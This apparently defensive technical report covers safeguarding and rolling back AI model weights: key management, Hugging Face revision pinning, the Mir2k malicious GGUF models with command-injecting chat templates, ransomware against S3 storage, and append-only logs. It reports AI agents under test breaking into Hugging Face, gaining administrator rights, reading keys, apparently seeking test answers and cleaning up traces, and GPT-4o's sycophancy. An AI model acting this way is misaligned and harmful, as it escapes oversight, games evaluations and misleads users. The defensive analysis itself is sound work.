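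A company can permanently remove an encrypted model by destroying its key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including backups that are hard to reach. NSA's 2025 guide lists this method, called cryptographic erase, among the ways to clear a drive before reuse.

### Key-service outages and lost keys

When a key service fails, servers that have already loaded their models keep working because the weights are in memory. New servers can't start, and crashed servers can't restart. An hour-long outage might go unnoticed on a quiet night but stop a busy service that is adding machines.

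A rollback is especially vulnerable to a key service failure because it may be needed when an intruder has damaged the service. If staff log in to the key service through the system that the intruder broke into, they may have to shut off their own access to the keys. Saving the data keys on each server would allow restarts while the key service is down, but anyone who took over a server would also get the keys. A second key service at another site, with its own logins, is safer but costs more to run.

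Losing a master key is worse than an outage because every model version that depends on the key becomes permanently unreadable. This can happen if the module storing the key breaks or an administrator deletes a key that seems unused. Routine checks of the archive will not reveal the loss because the encrypted files still match their hashes and signatures.

One protection is to split a backup of the master key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it, and give them to different people. If each share has a 5 per cent chance of going missing over the life of the archive, independently of the others, the chance of losing three or more is about 0.12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single backup copy. A thief would also need three shares instead of one copy.

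The operator should also test the keys by regularly decrypting an archived version on a clean machine and comparing its hash with that of the original. This checks the key service, the wrapped keys and the stored files together, and shows how long a real restoration would take.

It may be better not to encrypt an unmodified open model. Anyone can download the weights, so they aren't secret, and hashes and signatures can detect tampering without the risk of losing a decryption key. Encryption makes more sense for a company's own fine-tuned model because theft would do more harm. Its decryption key also needs more careful backups, because no public site has another copy of the model.

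## Version histories on Hugging Face, and files changed after release

Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository that records every change to its files, so a user can load an exact earlier version, and an investigator can often see when a file changed. In November 2026, an account called Mir2k published two models there and altered them a few days later. The history showed when the models changed, but restoring the earlier versions would not have been safe.

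### From a commit to the bytes of a file

Hugging Face repositories use Git. Each saved change is a commit, which records the state of every file, the author, the date, a short message and the name of the previous commit. Git computes a 40-character hash of all this and uses it as the commit's name.

For each weight file, Git stores only a short pointer with the file's SHA-256 hash and size. One reason, according to Hugging Face's *Xet*, is that copying a Git repository normally downloads every past revision of every file, which for a model could mean many gigabytes the user never needs.

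The commit's name still depends on the weights, because it is computed from the pointers to them. Editing an old commit changes the names of all later commits, because each commit includes the name of the one before it.

Git computes commit names with SHA-1, an older hash function. Researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash, but an attacker would have to prepare both files in advance, and Git checks for the known attack methods. An operator who records each weight file's SHA-256 hash along with the commit name doesn't have to rely on SHA-1.

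### How Xet stores the data

Hugging Face originally stored large files with Git LFS, a Git extension that saves a complete new copy of a file whenever it changes. This is wasteful for GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, because a GGUF file holds the weights, the settings and usually the chat template together. Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks* notes that changing one line of settings meant uploading and storing several gigabytes again.

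Its replacement, Xet, splits files into chunks of about 64 kilobytes and stores each distinct chunk once. It runs a small calculation over the bytes and starts a new chunk wherever the result matches a set pattern. The boundaries therefore depend on the nearby content, so an insertion usually changes only the chunk that contains it. With fixed-length chunks, inserting one byte near the start of a file would shift everything after it and change all the later chunks.

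Hugging Face's *Deduplication* describes what happens during an upload:

1. The user's software splits the file into chunks and computes a hash for each.
2. It looks for those hashes among the chunks in the current upload and in a local record of earlier ones. It also checks a sample against everything in Xet.
3. It groups the new chunks into blocks of 64 megabytes and uploads them.
4. Xet stores each block under the block's own hash.

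A 140-gigabyte model has about 2.2 million chunks, which fill about 2,200 blocks. Smaller chunks would reveal more repetition, but Hugging Face's *From Chunks to Blocks* (2025) warns that they would add a lot of work for its servers and users.

Xet is content-addressed storage. According to *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026), it identifies chunks, blocks and whole files by their hashes. Spoczynski and Melara write that such storage makes tampering "immediately detectable", but this is true only for users who request data by its original hash. A user who requests the newest version gets whatever the owner uploaded last.

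### Pinning a revision

Revision pinning means loading one exact version of a model, named by its hash. In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, the user adds the commit's name to the loading command:

```
AutoModel.from_pretrained("company/model", revision="<commit name>")
```

If the `revision` setting names a commit, the Hugging Face library fetches the files from that commit, even if the owner has since uploaded new ones. Without the setting, the library uses the newest commit on the main branch, so a server that restarts after the owner updates the model can load a different model from the one it ran before. The setting also accepts a branch or a tag, but the owner can point either one to a different commit.

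The ready-made instructions on Hugging Face model pages don't pin a commit. The Python code for Unsloth's *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF* names only the repository. The llama.cpp commands for Unsloth's *Inkling-2-Mini-GGUF* name the repository and the compressed version to use, but no commit. The site shows such instructions on many model pages, not only Unsloth's. A llama.cpp user can instead download the file from a chosen commit, check its hash, and run the program on the local copy.

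Pinning also helps against the abandoned-account attack that Unit 42 demonstrated. The attacker's new repository would not contain the pinned commit, so the download would fail. But a pin only selects a version, so the operator should still compare the hashes of the downloaded files with recorded values, and pin any other repository that supplies code or a tokenizer.

Users who pin a version also miss corrections. If a publisher fixes a faulty chat template, these users keep the faulty one until someone reviews the update and changes the pin, so someone has to be responsible for doing this.

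### What an owner can rewrite or delete

An owner can squash a repository, replacing its whole history with a single commit. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* suggests this for repositories with thousands of commits, which become slow to use, and warns that it can't be undone. For example, the history of meganariley's small test repository, *test-squash*, lists one commit, and all three files carry that commit's message and date. A visitor can't tell from the page what the files contained before or when they last changed.

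Owners sometimes have an innocent reason to remove old versions, such as freeing storage. In the forum thread *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?*, a paying user complained that the temporary training checkpoints they uploaded and deleted kept adding to their storage. Deleting a file removes it from the newest version, but the older versions remain. According to an answer in another thread, *Will the Space Used in Hugging Face LFS Be Freed*, owners can remove those too in the repository's settings. An owner can also delete the whole repository.

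Someone who steals the owner's credentials may be able to do the same, and so may someone who breaks into the hub itself, as an AI agent system did in July 2026. A user who has pinned a deleted commit will probably notice, because a new download will fail. By then the old version can no longer be fetched from the hub, so an operator who depends on a model should keep a copy elsewhere.

### The Mir2k files

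On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the Malspark project. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the scan found five malicious models, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

*Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), on the Japanese site Local Model Watch, describes the scan in more detail. It covered 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, which held 2.56 petabytes of weights. The scanner read only the beginning and end of each file, and it analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. Düzgün then reviewed the suspicious cases by hand and set aside files that other researchers had made for testing. This kind of scan can't find a backdoor in the weights, such as Tanveer's, so Hugging Face may have more malicious models than the five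 found.

Three of the five were identical copies of one model from an account called timdedid. Their templates targeted AI agents that have permission to run commands. The other two came from Mir2k, whose owner changed them after release:

| Date in November | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 | The new Mir2k account creates 14 repositories, 12 of them empty, and uploads the first model |
| 24 | Mir2k uploads the second model |
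| 26 | Mir2k changes both chat templates, then changes them again about nine hours later. Düzgün's scan counts 1,502 downloads of the five malicious models |
| 27 | Düzgün publishes the findings. The count has reached 2,428 |
| 28 | The count reaches 2,807. Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories |

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the interval between the two changes and the last count. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that Mir2k named the empty repositories after models people were expecting, perhaps to have them ready for later attacks.

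Each Mir2k file contained a Windows program after the end of the weights. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts listed in the file's header, so it ignored the program and the model worked normally. The new template made the model begin every answer with a command. If a user ran that command, it started the hidden program, which could steal saved passwords and let the attacker control the computer. Loading the model did not start the program. Safetensors files can't hide a program this way, because the standard loader rejects a file with extra data at the end, but a malicious template can accompany a model in either format.

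The number of people affected is unknown because Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person can download a file several times. Düzgün's report explains this in the text, although its headline mentions victims. The two Mir2k models had 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. They also accounted for most of the 926 downloads added between the two counts, so many users probably received the version with the altered template.

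The alteration would have been hard to spot in the list of changes. A GGUF repository keeps the template in the same file as the weights, so the commit shows only a new hash in the pointer, as it would for a harmless update to the weights. Safetensors repositories usually keep the template in a separate text file, where a reader can see which lines changed.

### Why the earlier version was not safe

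The table compares three users of a Mir2k model.

| User | Template in use on 27 November | Hidden program in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded the model on 25 November and pinned that commit | Original | Yes |
| Downloaded it on 25 November without a pin, then fetched the newest version on 27 November | Altered | Yes |
| Downloaded it on 27 November and pinned that commit | Altered | Yes |

Pinning protected the first user from the altered template, but it would have kept the third user on the malicious version even if the owner had later repaired it.

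Suppose the second user notices the strange commands and goes back to the version from 25 November. The commands stop and the model answers normally, but the hidden program is still on the disk, where anyone who can run commands on that computer could extract and start it. Neither repository ever held a known-good version, so the operator would have to get a similar model from another publisher and inspect it.

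Comparing hashes would not have revealed the program, because it was already there when Hugging Face first computed them. The German site KIberblick, in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), advises operators to record the commit and SHA-256 hash of each version they have checked, but warns that a hash shows only that a file is unchanged. Operators therefore have to inspect a file before relying on its hash. One useful test for GGUF files is to calculate from the header where the weights end and compare that position with the file's length.

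Ordinary virus scanning is a weak substitute. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus engines did not flag the live files. KIberblick reports that Hugging Face's own virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, which excludes most language models.

Düzgün released a tool, gguf-radar, that looks for hidden data and suspicious templates and can write a clean file with the same weights. KIberblick had not tested the tool and advises running it in isolation. The clean file has a new hash, so the operator needs to record and sign that hash before using the file. Operators can also give llama.cpp a template they have reviewed themselves. This would have kept the Mir2k commands from appearing for any of the three users, but it would have left the program in the file.

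The history was more useful for dating the attack. A user who knew when they had downloaded a Mir2k model could tell whether they had the altered template. However, Git normally takes a commit's date from the computer that made it, so an attacker can falsify the date by changing that computer's clock. The attacker could also have squashed the history on 26 November, leaving a single commit with that date and no public record of the earlier template.

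On 29 November, KIberblick used a SHA-256 hash to identify a copy of one of the timdedid files on Ollama, a different site for sharing models. The 'page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick needed only the manifest to check the hash, not the model itself. An operator can search internal registries, caches and backups for the same hashes, which will find renamed copies but not edited ones.

ThreatRoundup tells users who find one of these files to delete it. KIberblick advises keeping it until someone decides whether it is needed as evidence, which is the better rule for a company. Staff can move the file to isolated storage and block servers from loading it.

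### What it costs to keep versions

A 140-gigabyte model has about 70 billion weights at two bytes each, and 50 releases of it take up 7 terabytes. A full training checkpoint is much larger. To resume training exactly, developers usually also save a more precise four-byte copy of each weight and two four-byte running averages, which the training method uses to decide how to adjust that weight. The averages are called the optimiser state. The total is 14 bytes per weight:

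70 billion × 14 bytes = 980 gigabytes

A thousand such checkpoints take up about a petabyte, or 1,000 terabytes.

*Waiting to Decompress* (Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of $200,000 a year for storing one pebibyte (about 1,126 terabytes) on Amazon's S3 storage service, or about $178 per terabyte.

| Versions kept | Storage | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 releases | 7 TB | $1,240 |
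| 1,000 full checkpoints | 1,000 TB | $178,000 |
| The weights alone from 1,000 checkpoints | 140 TB | $25,000 |
| Every twentieth full checkpoint | 50 TB | $8,900 |

These are rough figures. Cloud prices vary with the region and how quickly the customer needs the data back, and a small archive can cost more per terabyte than a large one. Copying data out of the cloud usually costs extra. But even at twice the price, keeping one more release would cost only about $50 a year, so cost is a poor reason to delete releases, though it is a good reason to thin out training checkpoints.

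### How much chunk deduplication saves

Model-hub storage grew from 0.28 petabytes to more than 77, according to slides for *ZipLLM* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026). At the price above, 77 petabytes would cost almost $14 million a year.

Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, found that about 1.2 million of the 5.7 million model files on Hugging Face were exact copies of others. Removing them would save 8.2 per cent of the storage space. They also measured how much space they could save by storing repeated parts only once in a sample of 1,742 models totalling 20 terabytes.

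| Parts compared | Space saved | Processing speed (MB per second) | Distinct hashes to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 3.8% | 6,503 | 5,683 |
| Layers | 7.5% | 1,290 | 63,878 |
| Tensors | 11.1% | 1,350 | 452,109 |
| Chunks | 12.1% | 52 | 221,818,920 |

Chunks saved the most space, but only slightly more than tensors did, and they took far longer to process. At 52 megabytes per second, splitting a 140-gigabyte model into chunks would take about 45 minutes.

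Chunking saves little here because fine-tuning tends to make small changes throughout a model. A 64-kilobyte chunk contains about 32,000 two-byte weights. If fine-tuning changes only one weight in 10,000, scattered at random, the chance that a given chunk stays the same is:

0.9999³²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04

Xet would then have to store 96 per cent of the file again. It saves much more space when large parts of the files are identical. Wang and colleagues report that Hugging Face reduced one repository of GGUF files from 191 gigabytes to 97.

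Tampering that changes few weights also leaves most chunks unchanged. Tanveer's backdoor altered about 5,600 weights in Phi-2, so it could affect at most about 5,600 chunks, or 6 per cent of the 5.6-gigabyte model. An investigator with the original could compare the two models' lists of chunks and search only the chunks that differ.

### Storing only the differences

Even when fine-tuning changes most weights, it usually changes each one only slightly. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *ZipLLM*, exploit this by storing a fine-tuned model as its difference from the base model. The program compares the two models bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ:

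| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Base weight, 0.5 | 0011 1111 0000 0000 |
| Fine-tuned weight, about 0.504 | 0011 1111 0000 0001 |
| Difference | 0000 0000 0000 0001 |

The differences are mostly zeros, so an ordinary compression program can shrink them a great deal. Flipping the marked bits in the base model restores the fine-tuned model byte for byte.

This and the removal of repeated tensors together saved 54 per cent of the space across 3,048 models. In the 2025 tests, an earlier version of the system saved 49.5 per cent, compared with 34.6 per cent for a method that removed duplicate files and compressed each model separately. It restored data at 1,220 megabytes per second, so a 140-gigabyte model would take about two minutes, a small delay in most rollbacks.

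But the versions then depend on one another. If someone deletes or damages the base model, the operator can't restore any version stored as a difference from it. Shared chunks create the same problem on a smaller scale, because one damaged chunk corrupts every version that includes it. The operator should keep a complete copy of at least the most important releases somewhere else, and compare the hash of every restored file with the original's.

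A saving of 54 per cent would be worth about $670 a year for the archive of 50 releases, which hardly justifies the extra dependence. It would be worth about $96,000 for a petabyte of checkpoints, but the published tests covered model weights, and the optimiser state in those checkpoints may compress less well.

Encryption has to come after either method, because it hides the repetition that both rely on.

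### Compression that loses information

Quantisation makes a model smaller by rounding its weights. This is useful for running a model on a cheaper computer but unsuitable for an archive. If the program rounds both 0.5012 and 0.5008 to 0.50, nobody can tell afterwards what the original number was. Converting the file back to the larger format does not recover the lost digits, so the converted file's hash will not match the original's, and the publisher's signature will not verify.

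After lossy compression, a model may still behave almost the same, but the operator can no longer use a simple hash check to detect tampering. When the check failed, they would have to decide whether rounding explains all the differences or whether someone has also tampered with the weights. Wang and colleagues report that Hugging Face considers lossy compression unacceptable for storing models.

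An operator can store each quantised model as a separate release with its own hash and signature. The 2025 paper suggests storing only the full model and the quantisation settings, then producing the smaller file on request. Hash checks would then work only if the quantisation program produced exactly the same bytes each time, so the operator would also have to keep the same version of that program.

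### Which versions to keep, and for how long

An operator should normally keep every version that has served users, with its tokenizer, template, manifest and signature, and a record of the server program that ran it. Storing a 140-gigabyte release costs about $25 a year, which is small compared with the loss if the only intact version disappears. For a model from a public hub, the operator should also keep the files as first downloaded and the name of the commit they came from.

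Any limit on how long old versions are kept should depend on how long tampering might go unnoticed. Düzgün found the altered Mir2k templates on the day they appeared, but the hidden program in the first model had been public for four days. Docker noticed the KICS attack quickly but still went back seven weeks for a clean image. A backdoor that only a rare trigger activates could remain hidden for months, so keeping only the last 30 days of versions would not be enough.

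Training checkpoints need a different rule because they are so large. One reply in *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?* advises users who don't need old checkpoints to store them in a temporary repository and delete it when the final ones are ready. That saves money, but the developer then can't return to a checkpoint from before bad data entered the training. A compromise is to keep all checkpoints until the finished model has passed its tests, and then keep full ones only from before each new stage of training or new source of data. For the rest, the developer can keep just the weights, which take up a seventh of the space of a full checkpoint. The developer can still run or fine-tune these, but can't resume the original training exactly.

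Attackers can also use old versions in downgrade attacks, and a hurried engineer can restore a withdrawn version by mistake. The operator should keep a separate list of versions that servers may load, and remove a version from that list as soon as someone finds a fault in it. The files can stay in the archive.

A company sometimes has to delete a version, for example if it trained the model on personal data that it must now erase. It can usually still keep the version's hashes, dates and commit names, which take up a few kilobytes and help staff identify any forgotten copy that turns up later.

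## Copies that an intruder with administrator rights cannot change

An operator who keeps a model, its hashes and its backups in one cloud account can lose all of them to a single stolen login. An intruder with administrator rights can replace the weights, write matching hashes and delete every older version. At least one copy therefore has to be stored where those rights don't apply.

Ransomware attacks test such copies well because the attacker tries to leave the victim with nothing to restore. *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025), by Halcyon, a company that sells ransomware protection, describes a campaign against customers of S3, Amazon's cloud storage service. Halcyon calls the attacker Codefinger and found two victims. Both were software developers, according to SC Media, and the attacks began in December 2024. Neither report mentions AI models, but weights stored in those accounts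 would have been just as exposed.

### How Codefinger took files hostage

Codefinger did not need a flaw in Amazon's software. The attacker found access keys that customers had leaked and picked out those with permission to read and write files. The attack then had four steps:

1. Codefinger generated an AES-256 encryption key and kept it on a separate computer.
2. Codefinger had S3 encrypt the victim's files with that key, through a standard option for customers who prefer to supply their own keys.
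3. Codefinger added a lifecycle rule, an instruction to S3 to delete files after a set time. The files had at most seven days left.
4. Codefinger left a ransom note in each folder, with a warning that any change to the account's permissions would end negotiations.

S3 encrypts files with a customer's key and then discards the key. Amazon's activity log keeps only a check value computed from the key, and nobody can recover the key from that value. Halcyon knew of no way to recover the files without paying.

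An intruder could use the same write permission to replace a model's weights with altered ones. Without a ransom note to alert the operator, the operator might not look at the backups for months.

### Why versioning alone is not enough

When object versioning is on, S3 keeps the old contents of any file that someone overwrites or deletes. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025) notes that victims who had enabled versioning could restore their data.

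Versioning helps only if the attacker doesn't delete the old versions. S3 has a separate permission for deleting them, so a stolen key that can only read and write files can't do it directly. But Codefinger could also set lifecycle rules, which can delete old versions as soon as one day after newer ones replace them. If an intruder overwrites a company's 50 stored releases on a Friday evening and adds such a rule, S3 may have deleted all 50 originals by Monday morning, even with versioning on. An intruder with full administrator rights can delete the old versions directly, without a rule.

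Halcyon advises customers to block the encryption option that Codefinger used, disable unused access keys and watch the logs for bulk encryption or new lifecycle rules. The block stops this method, but an attacker who can read and write files could still download them, encrypt them elsewhere and upload the results. An administrator could also remove the block. Amazon recommends short-lived credentials, which would make a leaked key useless sooner.

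### Locks that an administrator cannot lift

Immutable storage would have kept the original files intact, with Codefinger's encrypted files saved as newer versions. Amazon's immutable storage feature, Object Lock, protects each stored version until a set date and has two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can remove the lock, and an administrator can usually grant themselves that permission. In compliance mode, nobody, including the account's owner, can shorten the lock or delete the version early, and lifecycle rules can't delete it either.

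The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* describes an attack on Trivy, a program that scans software for security holes. The attacker could replace 76 of the project's version tags, but not the one that the project had made immutable. One tag is a small sample, but the same attacker faced both kinds of tag with the same access. Making a release immutable requires a small change in routine, because the publisher has to attach every file to a draft before publishing it.

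Someone can still upload an altered file under the same name as a locked one, and a server that loads the newest version will run it. The operator therefore still needs hash or signature checks to notice the change. If the intruder altered the model before the operator locked it, the lock protects the altered copy.

Locks also expire. Suppose a company locks each copy for 90 days, and an intruder changes the model on 1 March without anyone noticing. The lock on the last clean copy, from 28 February, expires on 29 May, and an intruder who still has access can then delete it. The company can prevent this by automatically extending the lock on every release still in use, since compliance mode allows extensions.

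An intruder can also make a locked, encrypted copy useless by destroying the decryption key, so the key needs equally strong protection. And Amazon eventually deletes locked files if someone closes the whole account.

### Copies in a separate account or offline

A copy in a separate account, with its own administrators and logins, protects against both of those losses. The backup account should fetch new releases itself, with read-only access to the production storage. If the production servers send the copies instead, they need credentials for the backup account, which an intruder could steal. The backup program should save each release under a new name and never overwrite an old one.

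An offline copy is stored on a disk or tape that isn't connected to a network. An intruder can't reach it remotely, whatever rights they have, until someone plugs it in, so it helps to have two disks and connect only one at a time. Staff should verify each release's signature before copying it, and connect the disk to a clean machine when they restore from it.

| Copy | Intruder with Codefinger's permissions | Intruder with full control of the storage account | Main remaining weakness |
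|---|---|---|---|
| Old versions in the same storage | Can delete them with a lifecycle rule | Can delete them | One account controls everything |
| Old versions with a compliance lock | Can't delete them | Can't delete them until the lock ends | Expiry, lost keys or a closed account |
| Separate account | Can't reach it | Can't reach it if no login works in both accounts | Shared administrators or login systems |
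| Offline disk | Can't reach it | Can't reach it | Old contents, physical loss, or an attack while connected |

Separate systems often share a login that people have forgotten. In July 2026, one stolen credential gave an intruder full control over several of Hugging Face's internal clusters.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The intruders were AI agents running on models that OpenAI was testing. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. They therefore had about two and a half days in which they could have made changes there.

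The evidence supports reports that the agents gained administrator rights in the Hugging Face intrusion. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, noze's summary of the company's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), dates this to 22:43 UTC on 11 July. Someone had mistakenly put a shared account in Kubernetes' most powerful group, and its credential gave the agents administrator rights across several clusters. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, also reports that the agents went from one container to administrator rights on multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

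The agents also gained permission to change source code and obtained a key that let them create valid identity tokens. Dubach reports that the company's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys, though the agents still read one object containing 136 keys. Neither Dubach nor noze says whether the agents could write to the storage that holds public models.

### What Hugging Face rebuilt and replaced

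In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face reported that it had rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the affected credentials and begun replacing others as a precaution. It advised users to replace their access tokens, which also helps protect models, because a thief with a publisher's token could upload altered weights weeks later and the change would look like an ordinary update.

The larger figure, that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which relied on information from Hugging Face. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, repeats the figure on the website of SANS, a security training organisation. *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, Red Sky Alliance's repost of an article in The Register, also repeats it. Both rely on the post-mortem, so neither independently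 confirms the figure. The company has little reason to exaggerate the damage, so the figure is probably about right.

Lee explains that the company rebuilt so much because the agents had scattered code from a hacking test across its systems, and investigators couldn't tell the code from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence on a machine. When in doubt, they rebuilt the system. This was faster than working out what each suspicious file was, but it was possible only because the company had images it trusted.

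The post-mortem lists "immutable infrastructure" among the measures that worked. The term means replacing servers from a fixed image instead of repairing them in place. This differs from immutable storage, because a company could replace its servers this way and still let an administrator overwrite the image.

### "No evidence of tampering" and proof of integrity

Hugging Face reported that it had verified its container images and published packages as clean, and noze adds that they match the expected digests. For public models, datasets and Spaces (small applications that users host on the site), the company reported only that it had found "no evidence of tampering". It did not explain in its disclosure how it checked them.

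The agents probably could not have changed the expected digests for the company's Python packages, because the company distributes the packages through PyPI, an outside index that publishes a hash for each file and does not accept a second file with the same name. Digests stored only inside the affected clusters would be much weaker evidence.

The findings on source code come from a review of changes. According to noze, the company found no unauthorised commits, while Dubach says the finding covers only changes that shipped to users. Dubach's narrower wording is safer, because noze also reports that the agents opened a pull request, which normally contains a proposed commit.

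"No evidence" means that investigators looked for signs of tampering and did not find any. How reassuring this is depends on how likely they were to find them. Suppose there was a 5 per cent chance that an intruder altered a model, and the search would detect 80 per cent of such changes. After a search that finds nothing, the remaining chance is:

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1%

If the intruder could erase logs, so that the search would detect only 20 per cent of changes, finding nothing lowers the chance of tampering only slightly, to about 4 per cent.

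Hugging Face's investigators had unusually good evidence. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it retrieved the agents' own logs from an outside machine and compared them with its platform's records. The company reconstructed about 17,600 actions, but these are the ones it was "able to recover", and noze reports that the agents spent part of the last day cleaning up. A simple search of the logs also found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators later recovered by decoding the agents' traffic.

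The company believes that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test. Altering public models would not have helped them do that, so tampering is less likely, but users have to rely on the company's account. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, later spent six days investigating at OpenAI, but InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) describes their work as an account of the agents' behaviour, which does not confirm the state of Hugging Face's files.

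### Hashes that users already have

Hugging Face could hash every model again and compare the results with its own records. At Dhekne's speed, one computer would need about 7.6 years to hash 77 petabytes. A thousand computers would finish in under three days if the storage could supply the data fast enough. But the intruder might have changed the records too, so a match would not prove that a model is unchanged.

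Users can check whether an individual model has changed. Suppose a company downloaded a model on 1 July and recorded the SHA-256 hash of each file on its own systems. On 14 July it downloads the same commit into an empty folder, so that its software can't reuse the earlier copy, and computes the hashes again. If they match, the new files are identical to those it downloaded before the intrusion. The company doesn't have to trust Hugging Face's logs or employees. A publisher's signature from before July would also work, provided the signing key was never on the hub.

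This method works best for popular models, because thousands of people may have old copies. If nobody downloaded a model before 11 July, the publisher may have the only record. One user's check can't rule out that an intruder sent altered files to other people, so the check is more convincing if users in different places compare results.

### Append-only logs held by another party

A company could record every model release in an append-only log, like the one Sigstore keeps for signatures. Each entry would contain the model's name, version, date and manifest digest.

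The log's operator can arrange the entries in a hash tree and regularly publish the root. Suppose an outside auditor saves the root when the log has four entries. After four more, the operator publishes a new root:

root of entries 1–8 = hash(root of entries 1–4, root of entries 5–8)

The auditor asks the operator for the root of entries 5–8, combines it with the saved root and checks that the result equals the new root. If someone has changed entry 2, the root of the first four entries no longer matches the saved one, and the check fails. The operator can't find a false value that passes the check without breaking the hash function.

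Someone outside the company has to keep the old roots, because if the company keeps the whole log, an intruder with administrator rights can build a new tree with false entries and publish its root. A dishonest operator could also show different logs to different people, so auditors need to compare the roots they receive. Storing the roots takes little space, since a SHA-256 root is 32 bytes and a year of daily roots is less than 12 kilobytes. To show that one entry is in a log of a million entries, the operator has to supply only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

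A model hub could use such a log to check all its models after a break-in. Suppose that on 8 July it had sent three universities the root of a tree listing every public model and the hashes of its files. After the break-in, it could rebuild the tree from its records for that date and compare the root with the universities' copies. If the roots matched, its list of hashes would be intact, and it could then hash the stored files and compare the results with the list. Any file whose hash matched would be the same as on 8 July.

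Changes after that date would need a separate review. The log would show that someone uploaded a new version on 12 July, but not whether it was the publisher or a thief with the publisher's token, so the hub would have to ask the publisher. If a thief uploaded it, the log entry would give the date of the tampering.

A company that doesn't want to reveal an unreleased model can log a hash of the whole entry combined with a secret random number. Outsiders can't read the entry from this hash, and the company can later prove what it recorded by disclosing both the entry and the number.

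### What the protection costs

Storage is the smallest cost for most operators. A second cloud copy of the archive of 50 releases would add about $1,240 a year. The 7-terabyte archive would also fit on one large hard disk. Writing all of it at 200 megabytes per second takes almost ten hours, but adding a new release takes 12 minutes.

Locks can raise storage costs because they also block legitimate deletion. Suppose a faulty program saves 100 full training checkpoints, each of 980 gigabytes, to storage with a one-year compliance lock. The company must then pay about $17,400 to keep 98 terabytes of unwanted files. An intruder could cause the same expense deliberately. Operators should therefore lock only releases and selected checkpoints, and limit who can write to locked storage.

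If the law requires a company to erase an encrypted model before its lock ends, the company can destroy the decryption key. But an intruder who could destroy keys could also destroy the archive, so it is sensible to require two people to approve destroying a key or changing the backup account.

Two-person approval causes delays when people are unavailable. If each approver has a 90 per cent chance of answering within an hour, independently of the others, a company with only two approvers has an 81 per cent chance of getting both answers in that time. With four approvers, any two of whom are enough, the chance rises to 99.6 per cent. The approvals must not depend on the company's ordinary login system, because an administrator might be able to create a second account and approve their own request. An intruder who can create valid identity tokens, as the agents at Hugging Face could, might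 not need a second account.

The compromised machines have to be rebuilt before a model is copied back, and rebuilding them takes much longer than copying. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and reported three days later that it had rebuilt the compromised nodes. The post-mortem's figure of a third of its infrastructure rebuilt may include later work.

Restore drills also take staff time. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, downloading, hashing and loading the files on a clean server could take roughly an hour and a half, most of it spent loading. Staff should run the drill with every production login disabled, to find out whether they can still open the backup account and get the decryption key.

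## Returning a live service to an earlier model: GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and restored the previous version. The cause was a faulty release, not tampering, but a company that discovers tampering has to do much of the same work to restore a live service. OpenAI also published an unusually clear timeline.

### The release and its withdrawal

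The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as pursuing people's approval instead of improving the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also fuelled users' anger and urged impulsive actions. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the subject, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

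| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release reaches all users |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended, and changes its instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | The rollback starts |
| Tuesday 29 April | All free users have the earlier version again, and paid users are to follow |

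OpenAI gives no date for the first complaint, but it monitored user feedback, among other signals, in the two days after the release. The last row comes from a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

The full rollback took around 24 hours, which OpenAI says it needed to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Some users had the faulty model for about five days, and OpenAI spent most of that time noticing the fault and deciding what to do.

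On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the operator places before every conversation. An operator can change it without loading new weights, so it works well as a stopgap. A prompt change would be less reliable after tampering, because a model running an intruder's weights might not follow the new instructions.

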